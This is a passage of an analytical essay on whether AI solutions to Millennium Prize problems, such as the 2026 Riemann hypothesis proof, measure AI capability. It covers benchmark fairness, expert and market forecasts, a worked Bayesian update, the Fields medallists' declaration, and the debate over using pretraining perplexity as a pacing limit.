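2. The compute budget. This means both the limit for each attempt and the number of attempts. In Epoch AI's further tests, Astra solved two of its five conjectures in only one attempt out of three. If its chance of success on such a conjecture is one in three, it has a 33% chance with one attempt and a 70% chance with three.
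3. The human help allowed. People can help by writing hints into a prompt, by choosing which of several approaches to continue, or by repairing a proof afterwards. A test could allow any of these, as long as every system gets the same help.
4. The reporting of failures. The organisers should publish every attempt, including those that crashed or ran out of money, with its cost.

The Erdős benchmark comes close to meeting all four conditions. OpenAI's October release met some of them after the fact by reporting the total number of problems and the average cost, but it included prompts for only ten results. Nobody outside the company could repeat the test, because OpenAI had not released the model. The advisory group had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*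 (2026) reports that OpenAI declined.

A fixed budget makes a test fair but also limits what it can measure. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, more than ten times the cost of all Epoch AI's attempts on the Erdős conjectures combined. Spending even $2 million on each of the 68 conjectures would cost $136 million. Independent testers can't afford that, so their benchmarks are much better at comparing models than at finding the most a company could achieve with one.

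## What forecasters expected

If famous problems are good markers of the pace of AI, people who follow AI closely should have been able to predict roughly when AI would solve one. Many tried, and most expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for at least another decade. Some of the low forecasts are better than they seem, because they were about a prize or a journal article, which would come long after the proof.

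### AI researchers in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences about when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). For one task, the AI would receive several long-open mathematical problems, such as the Millennium problems, and would have to "solve one without more input from humans". "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

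About 250 people answered each item by giving three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For the unsolved problem, the average curve reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. It reached 50% after 17 years for wiring a new house and after 22 years for routinely proving theorems fit for top journals.

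Researchers in the same survey gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The later date for the unsolved problem is consistent with this, since a machine could outdo every worker and still fail to solve a problem that none of them had solved. As a group, though, the researchers expected a Millennium problem to be solved at about the time AI overtook people at everything else. Two were solved in 2026, while AI was plainly still worse than people at many jobs. The researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the date, and the error in the order matters more for anyone who wants to use these problems as markers.

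The survey item covered the Millennium problems and other long-standing problems. The work on the two Millennium problems arguably did not meet its condition, because OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups of agents and Alpöge guided Claude. But OpenAI's model did meet it when it disproved the 80-year-old unit-distance conjecture without such help.

The 2050 figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the answers depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the first group consistently predicted later dates. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answer was 34 years and the second group's was 17.

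### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes over 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), about AI. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

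These figures combine a forecast about AI with one about the Clay Mathematics Institute, which decided whether a problem counted as solved. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he checked Clay's rules and found the two-year wait. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

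Although AI solved two of the problems in 2026, the two-year wait means that Mayland's 2% will almost certainly turn out to be right and that the median expert's 10% was too high. In June 2026, people betting on the prize itself in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* also put the chances too high, at 3% for an award before 2027 and 13% for one before 2028. Nobody had published an accepted solution yet, so the wait ruled out an award before either date.

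Williams reports that in the LEAP panel's thirteenth wave, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. One such event can't show that 10% was a bad forecast, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

It was already well above what history would suggest. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, so half of them are settled within a century of being posed. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six such problems falls within a given year is

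$$1 - 2^{-6/100} \approx 4\%$$

The superforecasters had therefore made some allowance for AI.

### Dates and odds for the Riemann hypothesis

Users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, forecast when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved. Mowshowitz records that their central estimate was in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved up to 2035 just before the proof. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. It would be unfair to score Tao's remark as a forecast, since he was speculating about an AI-assisted proof and not giving a probability, but few mathematicians had followed AI more closely.

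Bettors were no better prepared. Williams describes a market on Polymarket, where people bet real money, that gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds until the announcement. Manifold, where people bet with play money, had several related questions:

- In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* had a "yes" at 31%.
- In October 2025, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had "no proof" at 86% and a collaboration between people and AI at 8%. By February 2026, Manifold had these at 75% and 20%.
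- In April 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was at 3%.

The 3% forecast was about a single company, and the proof came from a different one. The question about 2028 had only about twenty participants and required publication in a prestigious journal, so its odds partly reflected how quickly they expected referees to work. The change in those odds is more interesting, because it shows that participants had begun to consider a joint proof more likely nine months before there was one.

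Claude gave the lowest figure. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted after the proof, it put the chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If a notable conjecture has a half-life of 100 years, its chance of being resolved in any given 40 days is 0.08%, which is higher than the chance Claude gave a determined attempt with a strong AI model.

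AI systems are generally competent forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. On 19 November, the day before the Riemann announcement, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers needed to learn how far this success extended to other kinds. A question about a 167-year-old problem, with no similar recent events to count, is far from ordinary.

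### Those who leaned the right way

At a seminar at Mid Sweden University in September 2025, someone asked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. He replied, "I'll put my money on AI" (his own translation, in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, 2026). He added that he could not predict the future, but he believed AI would be involved if anything happened soon, because people had struggled with the problem for so long.

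This was a forecast of who, not when, and it would have been just as right if the proof had come in 2045. It was still a minority view. Two months later, 230 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance on the question in isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it about twenty months after he spoke, only slightly later than he had predicted. A forecaster who believed him would have done much better than one who dismissed his statement as publicity. Mayland gave it weight, which is partly why his 40% estimate for 2030 was twice the median. LEAP found that forecasters with low estimates mostly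 ignored or discounted such statements. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

A forecaster who always predicted "not yet" would have had an excellent record until September 2026. For example, on clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters answering *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came.

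### Why most forecasts were too late

Some of the forecasts were old. Metaculus users don't all update their predictions regularly, so Mowshowitz assumes that an up-to-date estimate for the Riemann hypothesis would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. In a smaller Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predict when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median was August 2035 in August 2025. Ten months later it was December 2035, even though OpenAI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture by then. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and most had probably not updated them.

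A deeper mistake was to treat difficulty for people as difficulty for AI. Many LEAP forecasters with low estimates pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Others wrote that the rest would take "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond the reach of current AI. But the slow record reflects the limits of human mathematicians, who get tired, specialise and have careers to think about. They may also have spent less time on the Riemann hypothesis than its age suggests, judging by the title of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Anyone who worked on it risked having nothing to show for ten years. An AI system doesn't face that risk, and Claude could draw on parts of number theory that Alpöge hardly knew.

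Mayland foresaw this danger. He mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines and vice versa, and tried not to rely too much on his own sense of the problems' difficulty.

AI systems had also improved faster than expected on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard problems with known answers. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, the best systems solved about 2% of the problems at first, and people expected them to stay below 5% for years. Within months they were solving 10% to 25%.

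Forecasters have done better on other measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Benchmark scores usually rise in steps, so forecasters can extend the trend and correct it every few months. They have no such trend to extend for a famous problem. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was still unproved on 15 November 2026, so anyone looking only at whether it was solved would have seen no progress.

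Finally, outsiders did not know what the companies had. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model, and said it disclosed this partly to inform people about the pace of AI. People who judged AI by the models they could use were judging an earlier generation. Alpöge and Claude had their proof on 16 November but did not announce it until the 20th, so for those few days forecasters were still estimating the date of something that had already happened.

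Claude's forecast was a clearer example of the same mistake. When it later reviewed its 0.05% estimate, the biggest error it identified was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about the chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis in 40 days unless something has prompted them to.

### How far the proof should move someone

Suppose that at the start of July 2026 someone was unsure between two views of AI progress in mathematics. On the slow view, which was close to the Metaculus estimate at the time, the Riemann hypothesis had an even chance of falling within 20 years. On the fast view, it had an even chance of falling within two. If the chance is the same every month, the probability of a proof in the five months to the end of November is

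$$\text{slow: } 1-2^{-(5/12)/20} \approx 1.43\% \qquad\qquad \text{fast: } 1-2^{-(5/12)/2} \approx 13.45\%$$

Neither view made a proof likely by then, but the proof was about 9.4 times as likely on the fast view. Bayes' rule is to multiply the odds between the two views by this ratio. If the person gave the fast view a 20% chance in July, the odds were 20 to 80, and the proof changes them to

$$\frac{20}{80}\times\frac{13.45}{1.43} \approx 2.35$$

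Odds of 2.35 to 1 are a probability of 70%, so a person who leaned clearly towards the slow view should now lean towards the fast one. Someone who gave the fast view a 5% chance should raise that to 33%, and can still reasonably prefer the slow view.

The obvious objection to this update is that the problem turned out to be easier than expected. Häggström considers this mostly wishful thinking, but the calculation can include it. Suppose the slow view allows a 10% chance that the Riemann hypothesis happens to suit AI unusually well, in which case a proof is as likely as on the fast view. The slow view's probability of a proof then rises to $0.9\times1.43\% + 0.1\times13.45\%$, or about 2.6%. The ratio drops to 5.1, and a person who started at 20% for the fast view ends at 56% instead of 70%. The chance that the problem suits AI has to be set before the result is known. A person who would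 have put it at 1% in July can't raise it to 90% in November just because the proof arrived.

Choosing the problem after AI has solved it would be another way to cheat, because some famous open problems are bound to be easier for AI than others and will be solved first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the post that Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that this was a reasonable doubt about earlier AI results. He argues that it does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem in advance more often than any other.

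The problems that stayed open are also evidence, but only weak evidence. If each problem had the same chance of being solved, it was 87% likely to stay open through November on the fast view and 99% likely on the slow one. Each problem that stayed open therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the fast view by 0.88. Four of them would together cut those odds by about 40%, and the solution of Navier–Stokes in the same five months would more than offset that. But one can't just multiply all these ratios, because the results are not independent. For example, OpenAI's October papers helped Alpöge with the Riemann proof. Anyone who had already revised their estimate in September or October would also count the same progress twice unless they started from the revised figure.

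The numbers are invented, and other people would choose different ones. The exercise is still useful because anyone who does it has to write down what they would have expected on each view. It concerns only mathematics, and how much a proof reveals about other abilities, or about danger, depends on further assumptions.

### The odds on P versus NP

After the Riemann announcement, attention turned to P versus NP. By 23 November, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) was describing panic on social media that AI would solve the problem and break the encryption that protects banks, although most possible solutions would not break it. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software, pointed out that the probability on real-money markets of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 had risen to more than 50%, from 5% a week earlier.

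Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, and the two views from the worked update help to test that. If the 5% price was right, and the Riemann proof matters only because it raises the probability of the fast view from 20% to 70%, then the chance of solving P versus NP before 2028 rises most when the slow view implies no chance. In that case, the fast view implies a 25% chance, because 20% of 25% is 5%. The overall chance after the update is therefore at most 70% of 25%, or 17.5%. To justify 50%, the proof would have to provide more specific evidence about P versus NP, and there is little sign of that. The proof builds on Stepanov's method, which has no known counterpart for P versus NP.

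However, the original price of 5% was probably too low. Mowshowitz, who hadn't known the market existed, thinks so too. AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis less than a month before, and the price in a little-noticed market may not yet have reflected that. If the right price was already 15%, the same calculation allows up to 52.5% afterwards. Most of the jump would then have been a late correction, and the new price could be reasonable even though the Riemann proof did not justify the whole change. Mowshowitz had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028, but he thought the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

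Traders may also have heard rumours. This is a serious possibility after a year in which companies solved famous problems with models nobody outside had seen. McKenzie had not placed a bet, partly because he did not think his own "whisper network" was better than the buyers'. Outsiders can't check whether traders heard rumours, and a price that rises on rumours can attract buyers who take the rise as evidence.

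The near-term price is the hardest to defend. With 37 days left in 2026, the market gave a 16% chance of a verified solution before the new year and a 50% chance of one before 2028. Together, these prices imply that a solution was about three times as likely on any given day in those 37 days as on a day in 2027. AI systems were improving, so one would expect the daily chance to rise, not fall by two-thirds on 1 January. The two prices are consistent only if traders thought that somebody might already have a solution and be about to release it, which nobody had done as of 3 December.

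## Do solved problems measure AI capability?

The Riemann proof is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at mathematics. Many people read more into it and take a solved problem as a measure of how capable an AI system is in general. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The system cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody had it.
2. Anyone can check the success without trusting the company that built the system.
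3. Good mathematicians failed for decades, so the problem is hard.
4. A system that solves such a hard problem has a general ability that it can use elsewhere.
5. A solved problem therefore measures how capable the system is.

The step from mathematics to a general ability is the weakest, but the other premises also claim slightly more than the evidence supports.

### Could the system have seen the answer?

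Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November, but an unpublished one could have existed. Mathematicians work on drafts for years, show them to colleagues and sometimes paste them into AI tools. Williams reports that other mathematicians had Alessandro Masullo's manuscript months before Alpöge's announcement. If one of them had discussed it with a chatbot whose maker trains on conversations, parts of it could have ended up in a later model's training data. Buckmaster had a similar worry about his Codex sessions.

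But there was no complete answer to memorise in either case. Masullo's draft has several problems and takes a different route from the Lean proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blow-up for three simpler models of fluids, but not for Navier–Stokes. At most, a model could have learned a promising method, and getting a known method to work where it never has before is a large part of ordinary research. For example, Stepanov's method had been in print for decades before Alpöge and Claude adapted it to the original Riemann hypothesis.

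A leak would still affect how much credit the system deserves. If the system had seen an unpublished draft containing nine-tenths of an argument, it did only the last tenth, but outsiders who had never seen the draft would credit it with the whole. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark gives models an offline library of older papers, which limits what they can look up but not what they saw in training. It is safer to claim that no complete answer existed than that the system started from nothing.

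### What a proof checker cannot confirm

Few achievements in AI are as easy for outsiders to confirm as a proof written in Lean. Dozens of people were able to check the Riemann proof using only Alpöge's Lean files, regardless of which model had helped write it. When a company announces that an unreleased model scored 85% on some test, outsiders have to trust the figure.

But checking a proof doesn't show how much of it the model contributed, which people need to know to measure AI capability. For that, they depend on the company's own account, such as Anthropic's report that Claude found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input.

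A valid proof at least shows that some combination of a model, a budget and a group of people could produce it, and before September nobody knew that any combination could solve Navier–Stokes. Any more detailed claim relies on the account of a company with a commercial interest.

### Hard for people, hard for machines

Suppose mathematics has 200 specialities and a certain proof needs techniques from three of them. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three. A mathematician who has mastered five specialities covers ten of those combinations, so a thousand mathematicians working separately cover at most 10,000, or less than 1%. The problem could stay open for a century even if every step of the proof was routine to somebody. A model with a specialist's knowledge of all 200 would not have this limitation.

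Real mathematicians collaborate, so the example exaggerates, but some of what happened in 2026 fits it. Claude did much of the technical work on the Riemann proof in areas that Alpöge hardly knew. The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that has been trying to get computers to prove theorems by understanding how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) admits that language models can now prove theorems without any of the group's insights. If machines find proofs differently from people, they may also find different problems hard.

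In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomes the possibility that some celebrated problems will turn out not to be especially difficult for machines with enough computing power. Nguyen writes that this would itself be a discovery.

Breadth is still an ability. A system that can combine techniques from 200 fields can do something that no person can, and a measure that detects this is working properly. But solving a problem that people have failed to solve since 1859 doesn't show that the system is better than people at everything else.

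How hard a problem is for humans also predicts, to some extent, how hard it is for AI. AI first solved mostly obscure Erdős problems, then the much-studied unit-distance conjecture, and later the Millennium problems. This order is imperfect evidence because companies chose which problems to try and when, but it is very probably related to how much effort humans had put into each problem.

### Tasks with a cheap test and tasks without one

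An AI system generalises when an ability it learned on its training tasks carries over to other tasks. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis does not generalise far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as science problems and programming, and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A program can score a million attempted proofs automatically, but a million wedding plans would need human judges, who would disagree with one another and might not be able to judge a plan until after the wedding.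 So one would expect models to be best at tasks that a program can score, and proving a theorem in Lean is close to the ideal case.

A fair test of this worry needs tasks that are as demanding as research but that no program can mark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. For each pair, an AI model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

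Claude Fable 5, which had disproved the Jacobian conjecture the month before, did best. It agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. Nearly all the models did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5's score of 60 per cent on 92 pairs is weak evidence that it has any research judgement of this kind. A person tossing a coin would get at least 55 pairs right, or 60 per cent, about one time in 26. Among a dozen such people, the chance that at least one would do so is more than a third. The scores are also too imprecise to rank the models, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

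The human figure is also unreliable. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and even their confident judgements after discussion reached only 68%. The 77% figure covers only pairs with a wide gap in scores, and to calculate it Baig and colleagues often had to combine one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than correctness, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

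Still, the result is consistent with the objection, and a comparison within the same field adds support. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents safety problems that public benchmarks can score, and the agents did well.

A long proof can't be easily tested at every stage, because Lean can check whether a finished step is valid but not whether an unfinished approach deserves another week. Claude's suggestion of about $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts was a very good judgement about whether an approach was worth pursuing. So models do have some research taste in mathematics, though it is unclear how much they have in other fields. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

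A fellow researcher told Häggström that AI cannot be truly creative, because no AI has posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that AI could hardly have passed this test yet. A question becomes that famous only after mathematicians have spent years on it, and AI has been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year. It would be fairer to have mathematicians compare new questions from people and AI without knowing which were which, though this would be another task with no easy test.

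### A measure that works only once

Now that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public, nobody can use the problem to test whether Claude's successor is better than Claude, or whether a rival model could have proved it in November. Four Millennium problems remain, and good replacements are limited. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's warning that people are mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

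Each success also depends on computing power and human help as well as the quality of the model. If 100 agents had solved Navier–Stokes instead of 10,000, the headline would have been the same, but people would have had reason to rate the model much higher. A series of solved problems can look like steady improvement in the models even when part of the progress comes from larger budgets.

Famous problems also attract AI companies. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett describes a race to solve the highest-profile problems as a way of demonstrating what models can do. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of an earlier declaration by mathematicians, says in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the main laboratories are in a "competition to the death" and are using mathematics to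 attract investment.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Open problems are less prone to this than most benchmarks because nobody can fake a proof of, for example, the Riemann hypothesis. But a company can assign its best staff to one problem and spend millions of dollars on it, and the result will then overstate what its model can do for a customer with an ordinary budget.

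In the same passage, Tao also writes that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a massive AI effort to finish the problem first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. That would hurt mathematics and make AI harder to measure, because if people hide their partial results, nobody can tell how much of a solution already existed when the system started.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

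Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. They include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Tao, who posted the text on his blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. Their complaint is that the companies' use of such problems as a benchmark harms the science and the people who do it, because the two groups have "severely misaligned" goals. Their argument runs as follows:

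- Mathematicians want to understand the basic structures of shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Over generations they have built up ideas and tools on which science and technology depend.
- Famous problems are landmarks for that understanding. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until students could learn it from a textbook, and some of the ideas eventually became tools for everybody.
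- Students and ideas are the profession's most precious resources. Supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and ideas spread through talks, conversations and careful writing. All of this takes time and human contact.
- Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow.
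- Rushed announcements leave no time to write a result up properly, pick out what is new in it and cite earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. AI's ideas will also never come fully to life unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and pass them on.
- Other professions face the same threat. Years of training used to produce results and understanding together, whereas AI increasingly delivers the results alone.

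The medallists add that AI could also deepen and speed up real mathematical study, but that this will depend largely on the people who control the technology. They call on mathematicians, companies and society to address the matter urgently, but make no specific demands. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week.

Solved problems can still measure AI capability even if all of this is true. The declaration is about the drawbacks of measuring it this way, and about no longer being able to infer an insight from a solution. Tao relied on that inference in March, when he said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. The November proof may well contain such a connection, between Stepanov's method and theta lifts. But mathematicians now have to look for the insight after the theorem is certain, and they may find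 less of it than they hoped.

Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the objections to seem weaker over time. What counts as understanding has changed before, for example with the arrival of computer-assisted proofs, or when the classification of finite simple groups grew to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully understand. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen compares the prestige of solving hard problems to that of finding a ship's longitude, a skill that once earned great rewards but that satellite navigation has made unnecessary. Nguyen's employer is competing in the race, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

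M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply Proofs and Prompts published alongside Nguyen's, was "completely dissatisfied" with the declaration for other reasons. Doğan writes that corporations of course have different goals from mathematicians, and that complaining about this looks naive. Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have rewarded people for the number of papers they produce for decades. In Doğan's view, it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient, and the medallists could have used their authority to press for a change in those rewards. The criticism also applies to measurement, since hiring committees were using output as a proxy for the quality of mathematicians long before anyone used it for AI.

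Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration, including the claim that mathematics faces a crisis. He illustrates its main point with his own attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

$$1,\ 8,\ 27,\ 64,\ 125 \;\to\; 7,\ 19,\ 37,\ 61 \;\to\; 12,\ 18,\ 24 \;\to\; 6,\ 6$$

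He found that repeated differences of $n$th powers always end in a constant row of $n!$, which is $3\times2\times1=6$ for cubes. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

Gowers declined to sign because he does not accept that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians see it that way, but others, including him, want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a way to do it. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. He says he has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company.

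### Perplexity as a rival yardstick

On 22 November, two days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a very different way to track AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If $q_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

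$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

For example, if a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its loss is about 0.80 and its perplexity about 2.2. Its average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.2 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

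OpenAI measures loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. But the difference multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with the lower loss would give the correct text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

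Unlike famous problems, perplexity gives a reading for every model, including those that solve nothing, and the same test text can be reused as long as it stays secret. No human can guide a model during the test. Perplexity can also reveal a trend before any famous problem is solved. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would take more than ten years at the earlier rate and about eighteen months at the later one.

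Pachocki's case for perplexity also bears on whether mathematical ability generalises. He argues that the many specialised methods in modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from a single process, learning to predict a huge body of text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. If one improvement is behind all of these, a solved problem in mathematics is a sign of progress in the others.

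Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he mainly criticizes loss for missing everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table combines his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by Lorica, The Rupture Brief and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The last column is an overall capability score that Anthropic calculates.

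| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 would look like the stronger of the two most recent models in the table if judged by loss alone, but o3 scores twelve points higher. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, the training stage where easily run tests matter most. This weakens the argument that relies on a single underlying improvement, because progress on open problems may depend heavily on training that favours tasks a program can mark.

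*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the usual design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity and still makes a mistake. The model with the lower perplexity is therefore not always the more accurate one.

Kaplan's other objections concern Pachocki's plan to use perplexity as a limit. Under it, companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could evade such a limit while giving up almost nothing, by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely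 capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would track loss, the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

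Pachocki had anticipated some of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that he acknowledged:

- It is hard to compare companies.
- The score does not translate into particular abilities that people could act on.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Each company uses its own private code, so a score of 0.80 at one company may be equivalent to 0.70 at another, and outsiders cannot check either score. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test, and they support the proposal despite its faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than tracking computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from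 using that power more efficiently.

Perplexity gives a continuous record of what is happening inside a company, but the company supplies the numbers, and nobody can say in advance which abilities a model will have at 0.70. Solving an open problem is a definite achievement that outsiders can verify, but it comes without warning and cannot be repeated. Open problems would also work badly as a limit, because a company that had agreed to stop once its models could solve a Millennium problem could comply by never having them try.

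### The uses that survive

Solved open problems are most useful as evidence against claims that AI cannot do something. The Riemann proof counts against the claims that AI could only rearrange known proofs or would never settle a question that had defeated the best mathematicians. One verified success is enough to challenge such claims, regardless of how many attempts failed or how much they cost.

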